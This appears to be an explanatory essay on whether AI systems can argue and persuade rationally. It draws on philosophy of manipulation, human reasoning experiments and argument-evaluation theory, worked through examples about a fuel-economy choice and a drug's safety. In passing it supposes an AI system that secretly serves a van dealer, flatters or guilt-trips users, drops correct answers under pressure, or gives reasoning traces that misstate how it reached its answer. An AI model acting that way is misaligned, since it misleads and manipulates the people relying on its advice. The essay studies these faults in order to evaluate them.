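# Whether AI systems can argue and persuade rationally

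## What it means to argue and persuade rationally

Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving them reasons that they recognise as reasons. Philosophers usually contrast it with coercion, deception and manipulation. People who test AI systems have adopted this contrast because a system that can argue with its users can also mislead them.

Suppose a woman owns two cars and drives each 10,000 miles a year. Her old van gets 15 miles per gallon, her hatchback gets 50, and she can afford to replace one. She tells an AI system that she will trade the hatchback for a hybrid that gets 100, because doubling the fuel economy must save more fuel than trading the van for one that gets 20. The system replies by calculating how much fuel each trade would save in a year. The van burns about 667 gallons and its replacement would burn 500, which saves 167. The hatchback burns 200 and the hybrid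 would burn 100, which saves only 100. She reads this and decides to replace the van.

She now has the right answer about fuel, but whether she reached it rationally depends on details the story leaves out. She may have followed the division, or she may have given in because the figures were presented confidently. The system might have made an equally neat case for the hatchback if she had leaned the other way. It might also have been following a van dealer's instructions.

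### Argument and persuasion

An argument is a claim, called the conclusion, together with reasons offered in its support, called premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains that the premises may guarantee the conclusion or only make it more probable. In the fuel sums they guarantee it, because if the distances and mileages are right, replacing the van saves more. An argument in this sense can exist without anyone discussing it. Arguing is the activity of exchanging reasons for and against a position, and it mostly starts where there is doubt or disagreement. The system and the woman began arguing about the cars when the system disputed her plan and gave reasons.

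McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", so long as the other person keeps some freedom in the matter. An effort that fails is therefore only attempted persuasion, and a chance remark that changes a stranger's mind is not persuasion because the speaker was not trying to change it. The condition about freedom excludes coercion. McKenna adds that a listener who moves the opposite way from the one the speaker wanted has not been persuaded. The mental state may be a belief, an intention or an attitude, which in psychology means a general leaning for or against something, such as a car or a policy, based on some mix of beliefs, feelings and past behaviour.

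O'Keefe's definition of persuasion does not include reasons. A jingle can persuade people without giving an argument, and a flawless proof can fail to persuade its reader. Rational persuasion involves both argument and persuasion, and it needs its own definition.

### Four conditions

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, supply one. Call the persuader A and the listener B. A rationally persuades B to take up an attitude if:

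1. A gets B to take it up;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B takes it up because B recognises at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of the above.

The word "only" makes condition 2 strict enough to rule out hypnosis, threats and bribes. A threat does give a reason of a sort, but it works by creating an incentive to hold the attitude, and Mitchell and Douglas do not count that as giving reasons. If the system had added that clever drivers always pick the van, it would have relied on flattery as well as arithmetic, and the exchange would no longer be a clear case.

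They also use "reason" in an objective sense, to mean a fact that really does count in favour of the attitude. Telling someone that a glass of poison is water gives them no reason to drink it, even if it seems to them that it does. An invented mileage figure would therefore fail condition 2 even if the woman reasoned from it correctly. This matters for AI systems because they can state falsehoods as fluently as truths, so finding out whether a system gave any reasons at all involves checking its facts.

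Condition 3 deals with a different failure, in which someone is persuaded but not by the reasons given. In Mitchell and Douglas's example, you telephone someone to urge her to buy a new phone because her old one is insecure and could leak her data. She does not care about privacy, but while you talk she notices how poor the sound is and decides for that reason that she needs a new phone. Her decision is sensible and your call caused it, but your reasons played no part in it. A transcript of the call would show reasons followed by agreement, just as a transcript of successful rational persuasion would.

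Under condition 4, speech that changes someone's mind counts as persuasion only if it was intended to do so. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can intend anything, but the company that runs it can.

Mitchell and Douglas claim that persuasion is rational whenever all four conditions hold. They find it plausible that each condition is also necessary, but they do not claim this because they only want to capture the core cases that nobody would dispute. So persuasion that fails a condition may still be rational. If language models turned out to have no intentions, condition 4 would fail in all their conversations (unless the company counted as the persuader), but it would still be an open question whether the woman had good grounds for choosing the van.

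### Coercion, deception and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) write in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that a coercer narrows a person's options until only one is rational to take, and that the target usually knows it. A deceiver instead influences the target's beliefs. In their example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house lies that the partner's mother is about to visit. The partner then cleans for a reason that would be good if it were true.

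Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses the listener's judgement, or exploits its weak points, instead of engaging it. Philosophers disagree about how to make this more precise. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a vulnerability in how the target makes decisions. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it, and people who find out afterwards feel played. On this view, deception is one form of manipulation, and framing a choice so that one option looks better is another.

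Rival accounts find the fault in how the influence relates to reason, whether or not the influence is hidden. In the simplest version, manipulation bypasses the target's deliberation or introduces something non-rational into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also describes a version by the philosopher Michael Klenk, in which the manipulator is negligent because he uses whatever method works and does not care whether it shows the target any reasons.

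The two accounts disagree about open guilt trips. Suppose the system had repeatedly and openly told the woman that only a selfish mother would keep the van, and she saw what it was doing, felt terrible and gave in. On the hidden-influence view, this is not strictly manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that people who know someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when they decide. They also suspect that most open guilt-trippers tried to hide their strategy and failed. On the rival view, it can be manipulation, because guilt changed her decision and the system never showed that the guilt was deserved. Ordinary usage favours the rival view here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among the clear cases of manipulation that are hard to explain on a hidden-influence account. But the rival view is too broad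 if it treats every non-rational influence as manipulation, because dressing up for a job interview would then count.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation need not bypass or subvert reason. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To get you to believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Your reasoning worked as it should throughout, but Gorin still judges that the man was manipulating you, because he cared whether his reasons would work on you and it was incidental that they were good. One can doubt that verdict, since you gained only true beliefs and good advice. If it is right, though, each of the man's arguments could meet all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions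 and still be manipulative, so the same argument could be both rational persuasion and manipulation.

Work on AI safety mostly treats rational persuasion and manipulation as opposites and builds honesty into the definition of rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, which is close to the hidden-influence view. It defines rational persuasion as the use of honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires rational persuasion to have transparent goals as well as relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Requiring transparent goals would exclude the man with the planned lie. It also means that nobody can establish that persuasion is rational just by reading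 the arguments, because they may not include the persuader's goals.

### The persuader's method and the listener's change of mind

McKenna distinguishes whether someone persuades rationally from whether the listener's change of mind is rational, and either can be true without the other.

McKenna's main example is a film that shows the horrors of modern factory farming, with only enough narration for viewers to follow the pictures. Nobody in it states a moral argument, and stating one would probably weaken the film. Mitchell and Douglas count only explicit statements as giving reasons, so the film falls outside their core cases. McKenna thinks the film does give its audience reasons, but his point holds even if it doesn't. A viewer who concludes that factory farming is wrong has responded to what the pictures show about the animals, and is no less rational than someone who reached the same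 conclusion from numbered premises.

The opposite case is probably more common with AI systems: the persuader's method is rational, but the reader's change of mind is not, or not fully. A message can consist entirely of evidence and argument and still persuade for some other reason, such as that its conclusion suits the reader's politics. The reader may also weigh the argument but give it too much weight because of its conclusion.

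McKenna's treatment of framing is more debatable. Suppose a speaker presents climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business and invention, and they come to see it as a serious problem. McKenna holds that they have changed their minds rationally, because the framing removed a block that had kept them from appreciating the evidence. That seems right if they then look at the evidence. But if they are persuaded only because they like the prospect of new business, the framing has replaced the evidence and the block remains. To tell which happened, we need to know why the listeners changed their minds, which the speech alone can't show.

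An argumentative style doesn't prove good faith either. McKenna describes a philosopher who claims to set out the arguments on both sides without spin but gives a heavily slanted selection. The fuel sums could be slanted in the same way, because they are correct but leave out what the two replacement cars cost.

### What a language model is

The AI systems that people argue with today are language models. Developers first train a model to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text that includes books, web pages and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including either side of most arguments that people have written down. To make it behave like an assistant, developers train it further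 on sample conversations and then on feedback. Some of the feedback comes from people, who compare answers and pick the one they prefer, and the training makes answers of that kind more likely. Other feedback is automatic, as when a program checks whether a sum is right or whether code runs, or a second model grades the answer against written guidelines. Checking a sum rewards correct answers, but a person's preference rewards whatever that person liked, which may or may not be the better argument.

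The finished model's output also depends on the text it receives. A company that builds a product on a model usually places hidden instructions before the user's first message. These set a task and a tone, and can also specify which side the model should take. The same model could be a neutral adviser on one website and a van dealer's sales agent on another, and write out the same fuel sums on both. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is working written before the final answer. Developers train this working largely by rewarding correct final answers. Depending on the product, the user sees the whole trace, a summary of it or nothing. Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the trace records how the model reached its answer, even though it reads as if it does.

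### From conditions to questions

Someone judging the exchange about the van could turn all this into a list of questions. Reading the transcript helps a lot with the first question and less with the later ones.

1. *Is the argument good?* Condition 2 requires real reasons, so the facts have to be true and have to bear on the conclusion. That calls for a standard of good argument, and for some idea of how well people do by the same standard.
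2. *Does the system respond to argument itself?* None of the four conditions requires a persuader who can be persuaded. Still, if the system would have dropped its correct sums the moment the woman sounded annoyed, something other than reasons was deciding which side it took.
3. *Are the stated reasons its own?* This takes in the intention in condition 4, and also whether the division had anything to do with how the system came to recommend the van.
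4. *Did those reasons move her?* Condition 3 turns on this, and so does the "only" in condition 2.
5. *Does persuasion of this kind favour the truth?* One conversation cannot show it. It takes many, in which the same system argues for true claims and for false ones, and perhaps some in which a second system argues back.
6. *Could it be wrong all the same?* A persuader can meet all four conditions while telling the listener only the facts that suit the persuader, and then someone has to decide what rules an AI system should follow.

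## How well people argue, as a standard of comparison

An AI system should not fail a test of rational argument for faults that most people share. Psychologists have measured these faults for decades and find that people's performance depends heavily on the setting. For example, many students who fail a logic puzzle alone solve it once they discuss it with others.

### The selection task

The best-known puzzle of this kind is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

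Many people pick the A and the 4, the two cards that match the rule's wording. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because consonants can have even numbers too, and the rule doesn't apply to the K.

Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to students alone and in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 10% to 20% solved it alone and 70% to 80% after discussion. Moshman and Geil concluded that reasoning, rather than imitation or social pressure, explained the groups' gain. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller gain, from 9% to 50%.

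The gain was smaller still in the largest collection of such discussions, *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021). It covers 1,579 people, mostly paid workers, in 500 online chat groups of about three. Before the chat, 11% had the right answer, and afterwards 33% did. Among volunteers from a university psychology department in a pilot, the share rose from 19% to 57%. The volunteers also wrote more messages, which Karadzhov and colleagues put down to greater dedication. If that is right, the benefit of a group depends on its members making the effort to argue.

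In 43.8% of the groups that reached the right answer, no member had solved the task alone. But discussion did not reliably lead members to agree on the right answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of the groups and gave credit only for fully correct answers. By that measure, 41% of groups improved and 4% got worse. All members agreed on the right answer in 11% of groups and on a wrong one in 13%.

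### Two accounts of what reasoning is for

Dual-process theories offer one explanation of why people do so badly alone. They divide thinking into fast, effortless intuition, called System 1, and slow, deliberate reasoning, called System 2. On this view, people reason privately, to catch intuition's mistakes. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Daniel Kahneman, the best-known writer on the two systems, called System 2 "often lazy" because people who answer 10 cents could have checked their answer but didn't.

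Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasoning so rarely corrects people's mistakes that it probably has some other function. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that it evolved to help people find arguments that will persuade others and evaluate the arguments others give. They called this the argumentative theory of reasoning, and later the interactionist theory. In their view, most inference involves no reasons at all, as when someone sees a stranger's face and instantly forms an impression of his character.

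Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, explains that arguments let people communicate even when they don't trust each other enough to accept a claim without reasons. Suppose Sarah plans to take subway line A and Martin tells her to take line B. If she doesn't trust his judgement much, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. Martin gets his message across, and Sarah accepts useful information that she would otherwise have rejected.

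Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe dual-process theories as popular in other fields but losing support within the psychology of reasoning. But they favor a rival theory, and De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, still calls dual-process models influential. The two accounts may not compete on every kind of reasoning. Mascarenhas (2019) regards Mercier and Sperber's theory as an important advance on one part of human reasoning, but argues that psychologists have long studied other parts that have little to do with exchanging reasons.

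### What the argumentative theory predicts

If reasoning evolved for persuasion, people should find mostly arguments that support what they already think, because a speaker who wants to convince someone gains nothing by supplying arguments for the other side. Psychologists call this tendency myside bias, or confirmation bias. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) report in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

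Mercier also expects speakers to be lazy, offering the first passable argument and improving it only if someone objects. Suppose Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah replies that it would lengthen hers, and he points out that she travels to work twice a week while he goes every weekday. Waiting for her objection takes him less effort than preparing for all the complaints she might make, including ones about rush hour, unsafe streets and the years when she had the longer commute.

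Listeners, by contrast, lose out if they accept bad arguments or reject good ones. Mercier therefore predicts that people will be demanding but objective when they judge someone else's argument, especially when they disagree with its conclusion. A general reluctance to make an effort would not explain this difference between speaking and listening.

In groups, discussion should therefore work best among people who disagree, because someone then has a motive to find the flaws in each argument. They must also share some aim, even if it is only a common interest in having accurate beliefs. For example, a couple choosing a flat have such an aim, but a van dealer and a customer may not.

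### Arguments against confidence

Groups may succeed simply because the person with the right answer sounds the most certain. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found some evidence for this in pairs solving easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did when it was wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate the two explanations. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it. After each answer, they read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer, and in none of the 35 cases where they had been right and read an argument for a wrong one.

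The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right answer after reading one argument, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had been right changed their minds. The most confident people were no less likely to switch than the others.

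A further control tested whether people were responding to the argument's logic or only to how it sounded. The researchers showed a new group the arguments for both answers, and 21 of the 50 who had been wrong switched to the right one. They then changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "can't tell" correct and the clever argument invalid. Only 1 of 26 people who had answered correctly abandoned that answer. This result comes close to meeting Mitchell and Douglas's third condition, that listeners change their minds because they recognise the reasons.

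Face-to-face discussion gave similar results. Among the 87 Swiss students whose answers the researchers analysed, 22% solved the three-person puzzle alone and 63% solved it in groups. Eleven groups had at least one member who began with the right answer, and all eleven adopted it, although in four of them another member was more confident. The researchers excluded one group that rejected the right answer on the reasonable grounds that widowers may count as neither married nor unmarried. Afterwards, 39% of the students, working alone, solved two new versions with different correct answers. This shows that many had learned more than to answer "yes" to the original puzzle.

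Confidence did matter on one of the arithmetic problems that Trouche, Sander and Mercier also gave to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, children with the right answer won over 14 of 15 groups. On a third, about a stamp collector who buys and sells, they won over only 8 of 13, and the most confident children often prevailed even when they were wrong. Earlier researchers had found the same with pairs of adults on a similar problem.

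All these puzzles have answers that a listener can check without outside information, which makes them the most favourable case for argument. Even so, more than half of the people who read a single sound argument kept their wrong answer.

### People's own arguments in disguise

If people judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's, they should reject some of their own when they don't recognise them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 people five short logic problems online. Participants chose an answer to each and wrote a reason. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds.

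On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and told participants that they themselves had given a different answer. The main analysis excluded the 53% who later said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They did so more often when their original answer was wrong (66%) than when it was right (41%).

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Writing a justification did not filter out mistakes. Among the people who later failed to recognize their own justifications, 24% abandoned a correct answer at this stage and 20% abandoned a wrong one. When those justifications were presented to them as someone else's, they rejected 69% of the ones for wrong answers and 43% of the ones for right answers.

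Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that the people who spotted the trick tended to have done well on the problems, so those who remained may just not have been paying attention. Inattention alone would not make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones. But participants who had been wrong now saw the right answer labelled as their own, and some may have kept it because it looked better, without judging the argument against it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people judge their own reasons leniently than that they judge other people's reasons well. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found a related difference in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, and their main result involved no such trick. In samples of 814 and 1,623 people representative of the UK, participants spotted inconsistency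 in other people's judgements more readily than in their own.

### Trust, motivation and ability

In most everyday arguments, unlike in logic puzzles, listeners have to take some of the premises on trust. Sperber and colleagues (2010) use the term epistemic vigilance for the checks people apply to what others tell them. People check whether the speaker is honest and knows what she is talking about, and whether the message fits what they already know and its conclusion follows.

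In a reply to critics, Mercier and Sperber (2019) argue that a speaker's standing should affect how hard people try to follow an argument, but not how they judge it once they have followed it. A competent audience finds a mathematical proof equally convincing whether a scoundrel or a scrupulously honest person presents it. Mercier and Sperber also report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluation.

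That works for arguments the audience can check completely. The woman choosing between her van and her hatchback can redo the division, whoever wrote the argument, but she relies on the system's honesty and competence for the new van's mileage unless she looks it up. If a van dealer runs the system, she has good reason to be more careful about that figure. Mercier cites evidence that people do discount an authority who lacks expertise or has a conflict of interest.

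Whether people check an argument at all depends partly on how much they care. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo included this in their elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking about the merits of a message. People with both the motivation and the ability to do that take the "central route", and the quality of the arguments strongly affects how persuaded they are. People who lack either take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most persuasion involves some of each.

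Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the idea by telling students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Some heard that it could start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years. Argument quality mattered more to students who might have to take the exam. For the others, it mattered more whether the proposal supposedly came from an expert commission or a high-school class. Attitudes that people form by the central route also tend to last longer. But people who think hard about a message can still be biased, and those motivated to reject it may spend their effort looking for ways to do so.

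### Objections and replies

That last possibility threatens Mercier's claim that people judge arguments objectively. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people to rate political arguments like those on social media, some well supported and some not. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, participants could tell good arguments from bad, but agreement with their own beliefs affected the ratings about three times as much as quality did. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists a successful replication by the same group in its entry for the paper, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role...*.

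Mercier replies that people may evaluate an unwelcome argument fairly and then think of counterarguments. If nobody is there to answer them, people can end up more convinced of their original view. This fits Edwards and Smith's results, and it would explain why messages in favour of flu vaccination do little while conversations with experts increase support for it. The explanation fits the political ratings less well, because those participants were rating the arguments themselves and still favoured their own side. Mercier says it is an open question whether prior beliefs bias evaluation from the start. On current evidence, "objective" is a much better description of how people evaluate short proofs than of how they evaluate political arguments.

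Critics also point to group polarisation, in which people who already agree discuss an issue and come away with more extreme views. Moshman himself acknowledges that groups can be less rational than their members. Mercier answers that his theory predicts this, because people who agree supply each other with new arguments and have little motive to test them. The answer is consistent, but it means that the favourable findings about groups apply only to those that contain real disagreement, and people often choose to talk to those who share their views. Group size may also matter. Mercier and Claidière, in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, note that large crowds are accurate when their members' opinions are diverse and independent, and that discussion tends to make opinions less so.

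The evolutionary claim is harder to test, since present behaviour is indirect evidence of what helped our ancestors. Some philosophers hold that reasoning did evolve to improve knowledge and decisions, but in groups. Others think that people learned to argue through culture. Mercier defends the view that the ability evolved, citing evidence that discussion improves reasoning in France, Japan and a traditional Maya community, and that even three-year-olds prefer real reasons to circular ones. In one experiment, they tended to believe a character who had seen which way a dog went over one who said that it went that way because it went that way. These findings fit an evolved ability, but they also fit a practice that every culture teaches early. The measurements of how people argue today don't depend on which explanation is right.

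A different objection is that some myside bias is not a fault. Someone shown a neat proof that 1 equals 2 can reasonably assume that it contains a mistake before finding one. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* uses a Bayesian model, which represents beliefs as probabilities, to show that giving more weight to arguments for one's own side can be rational under certain conditions. Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, argues that even predictable polarisation can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how to interpret it. Searching an argument for flaws can produce such evidence. Finding a flaw gives clear evidence against the argument, but someone who finds none can't be sure whether they missed one.

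Mercier accepts much of this. He thinks people should consider their prior beliefs and the source's trustworthiness when they decide whether to accept a conclusion, so a listener can appreciate an argument and still reasonably reject its conclusion. Prior beliefs can also justify suspicion of a surprising premise. But they don't affect whether the premises, if true, support the conclusion, and a listener who uses them to judge that support is making a mistake.

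### A fair yardstick for AI systems

The human standard is fairly high for short arguments that anyone can check. A competent person who has understood the right answer hardly ever gives it up for a bad argument, and one who is wrong has about an even chance of being corrected by a single good argument. An AI system that abandons a correct proof because a user offers a faulty one does worse than the Paris students. The standard is much lower on contested political questions, where people's ratings of arguments lean towards one side, and a system whose ratings did the same would be behaving as people do.

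People are also poor at raising objections to their own views and at checking their first argument, so it would be harsh to call an AI system irrational for those faults alone. But the faults do less harm in conversation between people, because someone usually objects. A user who trusts a system's advice may not object, so the same carelessness from the system would do more harm.

The choice of comparison group can also decide the result. A system that solved the selection task half the time would do better than nearly everyone working alone and the paid workers in online groups, but worse than Moshman and Geil's students, who discussed the task in person.

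## Three ways to grade an argument

Suppose someone asks an AI system about a new drug and it replies, "No trial has found serious harm, so the drug is safe." Logic textbooks have long called this kind of argument a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, because it treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Yet scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. A grader can judge the argument by its structure, its role in a discussion, or how probable it makes its conclusion.

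### Validity and defeasible support

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The drug argument is not valid as it stands, because every trial could have missed the harm. One more premise makes it valid:

1. If the drug caused serious harm, a trial would have found it.
2. No trial has found serious harm.
3. So the drug does not cause serious harm.

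A valid argument can still have false premises, and premise 1 is doubtful. A trial with 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Adding the premise has exposed the weakest part of the case for the drug, though it hasn't made the case stronger.

Most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning the premises give a good reason for the conclusion but new information can defeat it. Such arguments are not valid and don't need to be. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, until you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Likewise, the clean trials are a reason to think the drug is safe until you learn that they lasted only six weeks.

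### Schemes and critical questions

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton catalogued the patterns that defeasible arguments follow, which he called argument schemes. The idea goes back to Aristotle. Walton's 2008 list, published with two colleagues, has about 60 schemes, each with critical questions that help a listener look for weak points.

The drug argument follows a scheme in which a claim is judged false because people would know if it were true, and they don't. Here the claim is that the drug does serious harm. Walton's three critical questions apply as follows.

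- How far has the search for evidence got? The system should be able to report how many patients took the drug, for how long, and which harms the researchers looked for.
- Who has to prove what? Drug companies normally have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, so it is not enough that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.
- How strong does the proof need to be? A healthy person with a mild headache can demand more than a patient who will die without treatment.

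If the system adds that a medical regulator considers the drug safe, it is also using the argument from expert opinion, which has its own six questions: is the source a credible expert, is the subject in the expert's field, what exactly did the expert assert, is the expert trustworthy, do other experts agree, and what evidence is the opinion based on? The expert's exact assertion needs special care with an AI system, because the system may misreport what a real regulator said.

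The questions are a good checklist, but they don't produce a grade. Walton and his co-authors themselves asked whether a listener who gets good answers to all six must accept the expert's opinion. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, reply that someone can always think of another question, such as whether the expert was unknowingly drugged. The answers also come in degrees. The trials may have been fairly large and fairly long, but the scheme gives no way to combine those answers into a verdict.

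An argument can fit a scheme even when its reason is irrelevant. Hahn and Hornikx's example is "The sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk." It fits one common reading of the argument from sign, which requires only that the conclusion is generally true when the sign is present. The sun does generally rise when cheese contains milk, but only because it always rises. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) raises a more basic doubt, since the fact that people often argue in a certain pattern does not show that the pattern justifies its conclusions.

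Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes software that helped clinicians argue about which patients should receive donated organs. Walton's schemes were often too general to guide the people writing the arguments, so the developers had to write versions specific to medical safety.

### Rules for a discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, of the University of Amsterdam, judged arguments by whether they help two people settle a disagreement reasonably. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, describes an ideal "critical discussion" in four stages. The parties establish that they disagree, agree on rules and starting points, exchange arguments, and then decide whose position was successfully defended. Ten rules govern the discussion, and a fallacy is any move that breaks one of them.

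Most of the rules are easy to apply to the drug conversation. Suppose the user asks how the system knows that the drug is safe, and the system answers, "Can you show that it isn't?" That breaks the burden-of-proof rule, which requires anyone who makes a claim to defend it when asked. If the user worries about long-term harm and the system refutes the idea that the drug is instantly poisonous, it has attacked a position that she doesn't hold. If it tells her that only an ignorant person would ask, it discourages her from expressing doubt, which the freedom rule forbids.

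Other breaches are harder to notice. The argument depends on the unstated premise that the trials would have found any serious harm. If the user challenges that premise and the system denies having assumed it, the system breaks the rule against denying one's own unstated premises. The system also may not treat "the trials were thorough" as agreed when the user never agreed to it, or switch between using "safe" to mean harmless and to mean legally on sale. It has to withdraw the claim if its defence fails, and the user has to withdraw her doubt if the defence succeeds conclusively. The remaining rules require relevant arguments, suitable argument schemes, and reasoning that is valid or becomes valid once its unstated premises are added.

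These rules exclude much bad behaviour, but they don't explain why one argument from ignorance is better than another. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) argue in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that we can't tell whether a speaker has shifted the burden of proof until we know whether their reason is weak. Some theorists call "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" fallacious because the speaker shifts the burden to the other side instead of giving a reason. But a lack of contrary evidence is sometimes a good reason, and then the speaker has met the burden.

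A discussion can also follow every rule and leave both sides with good arguments, and the rules provide no way to judge which side's arguments are stronger. The rules are still useful, even to someone who can measure argument strength. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, note that if one party silences the other, the strongest argument may never come up.

### Attack graphs

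Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied a method for working out which arguments survive an exchange. It ignores what the arguments contain and records only which ones attack which. Take three:

- A: No trial has found serious harm, so the drug is safe.
- B: The trials lasted six weeks and this kind of harm takes years to appear, so their results don't show that the drug is safe.
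- C: Researchers followed the trial patients for another ten years, so the trials did last long enough.

Argument C attacks argument B, and B attacks argument A. C is accepted because nothing attacks it. B is rejected because C defeats it. A is then acceptable again, because B was the only argument against it.

Dung's definitions make this exact. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if, for every attack on that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. In the example, A and B together are not conflict-free, and A alone is not admissible because B attacks A and A does not attack B. A and C together are admissible, and so is C alone.

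The most cautious way to choose among admissible sets is to start with the empty set and keep adding the arguments that the current set defends until none are left to add. The first round adds C, which nothing attacks, and the second adds A. Dung calls the result the grounded extension. A less cautious reasoner may choose any admissible set that is not part of a larger admissible set, which Dung calls a preferred extension. Here both methods give A and C.

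Preferred and grounded extensions can differ when two arguments attack each other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, so he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, so he was not. There are two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion, while the grounded extension is empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from. A third argument can break such a tie. Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Artificial Argumentation*, describe a patient with high blood pressure who could take either diuretics or beta blockers, but not both. The patient also has emphysema, which rules out beta blockers, so the argument for diuretics is accepted.

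Dung summed up the principle with the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best." This is also the method's main weakness for someone arguing with an AI system. Suppose the user replies with D, that the ten-year study lost touch with most of the patients who fell ill. D defeats C, which restores B. B then defeats A, so the drug no longer counts as safe. But the system can reply with E, and a language model can keep producing replies for longer than any person will keep reading them. Modgil notes that the outcome of a dialogue matches the logic of the parties' statements only if they make every argument those statements allow. If the user doesn't think of D, they lose to C even if C is a poor argument.

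Nothing in the graph checks whether C is true or even relevant. Later researchers added preferences and measures of strength, so that a weak argument need not defeat a strong one. But Hahn and Hornikx object that attaching weights is not enough, because some ways of assigning them are irrational. They also object that a ranking cannot capture how pieces of evidence interact. For example, many weak considerations may together outweigh a strong one. They think probability theory already supplies the missing rules.

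### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It treats the belief as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The simplest version uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

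The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The probability of a claim is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

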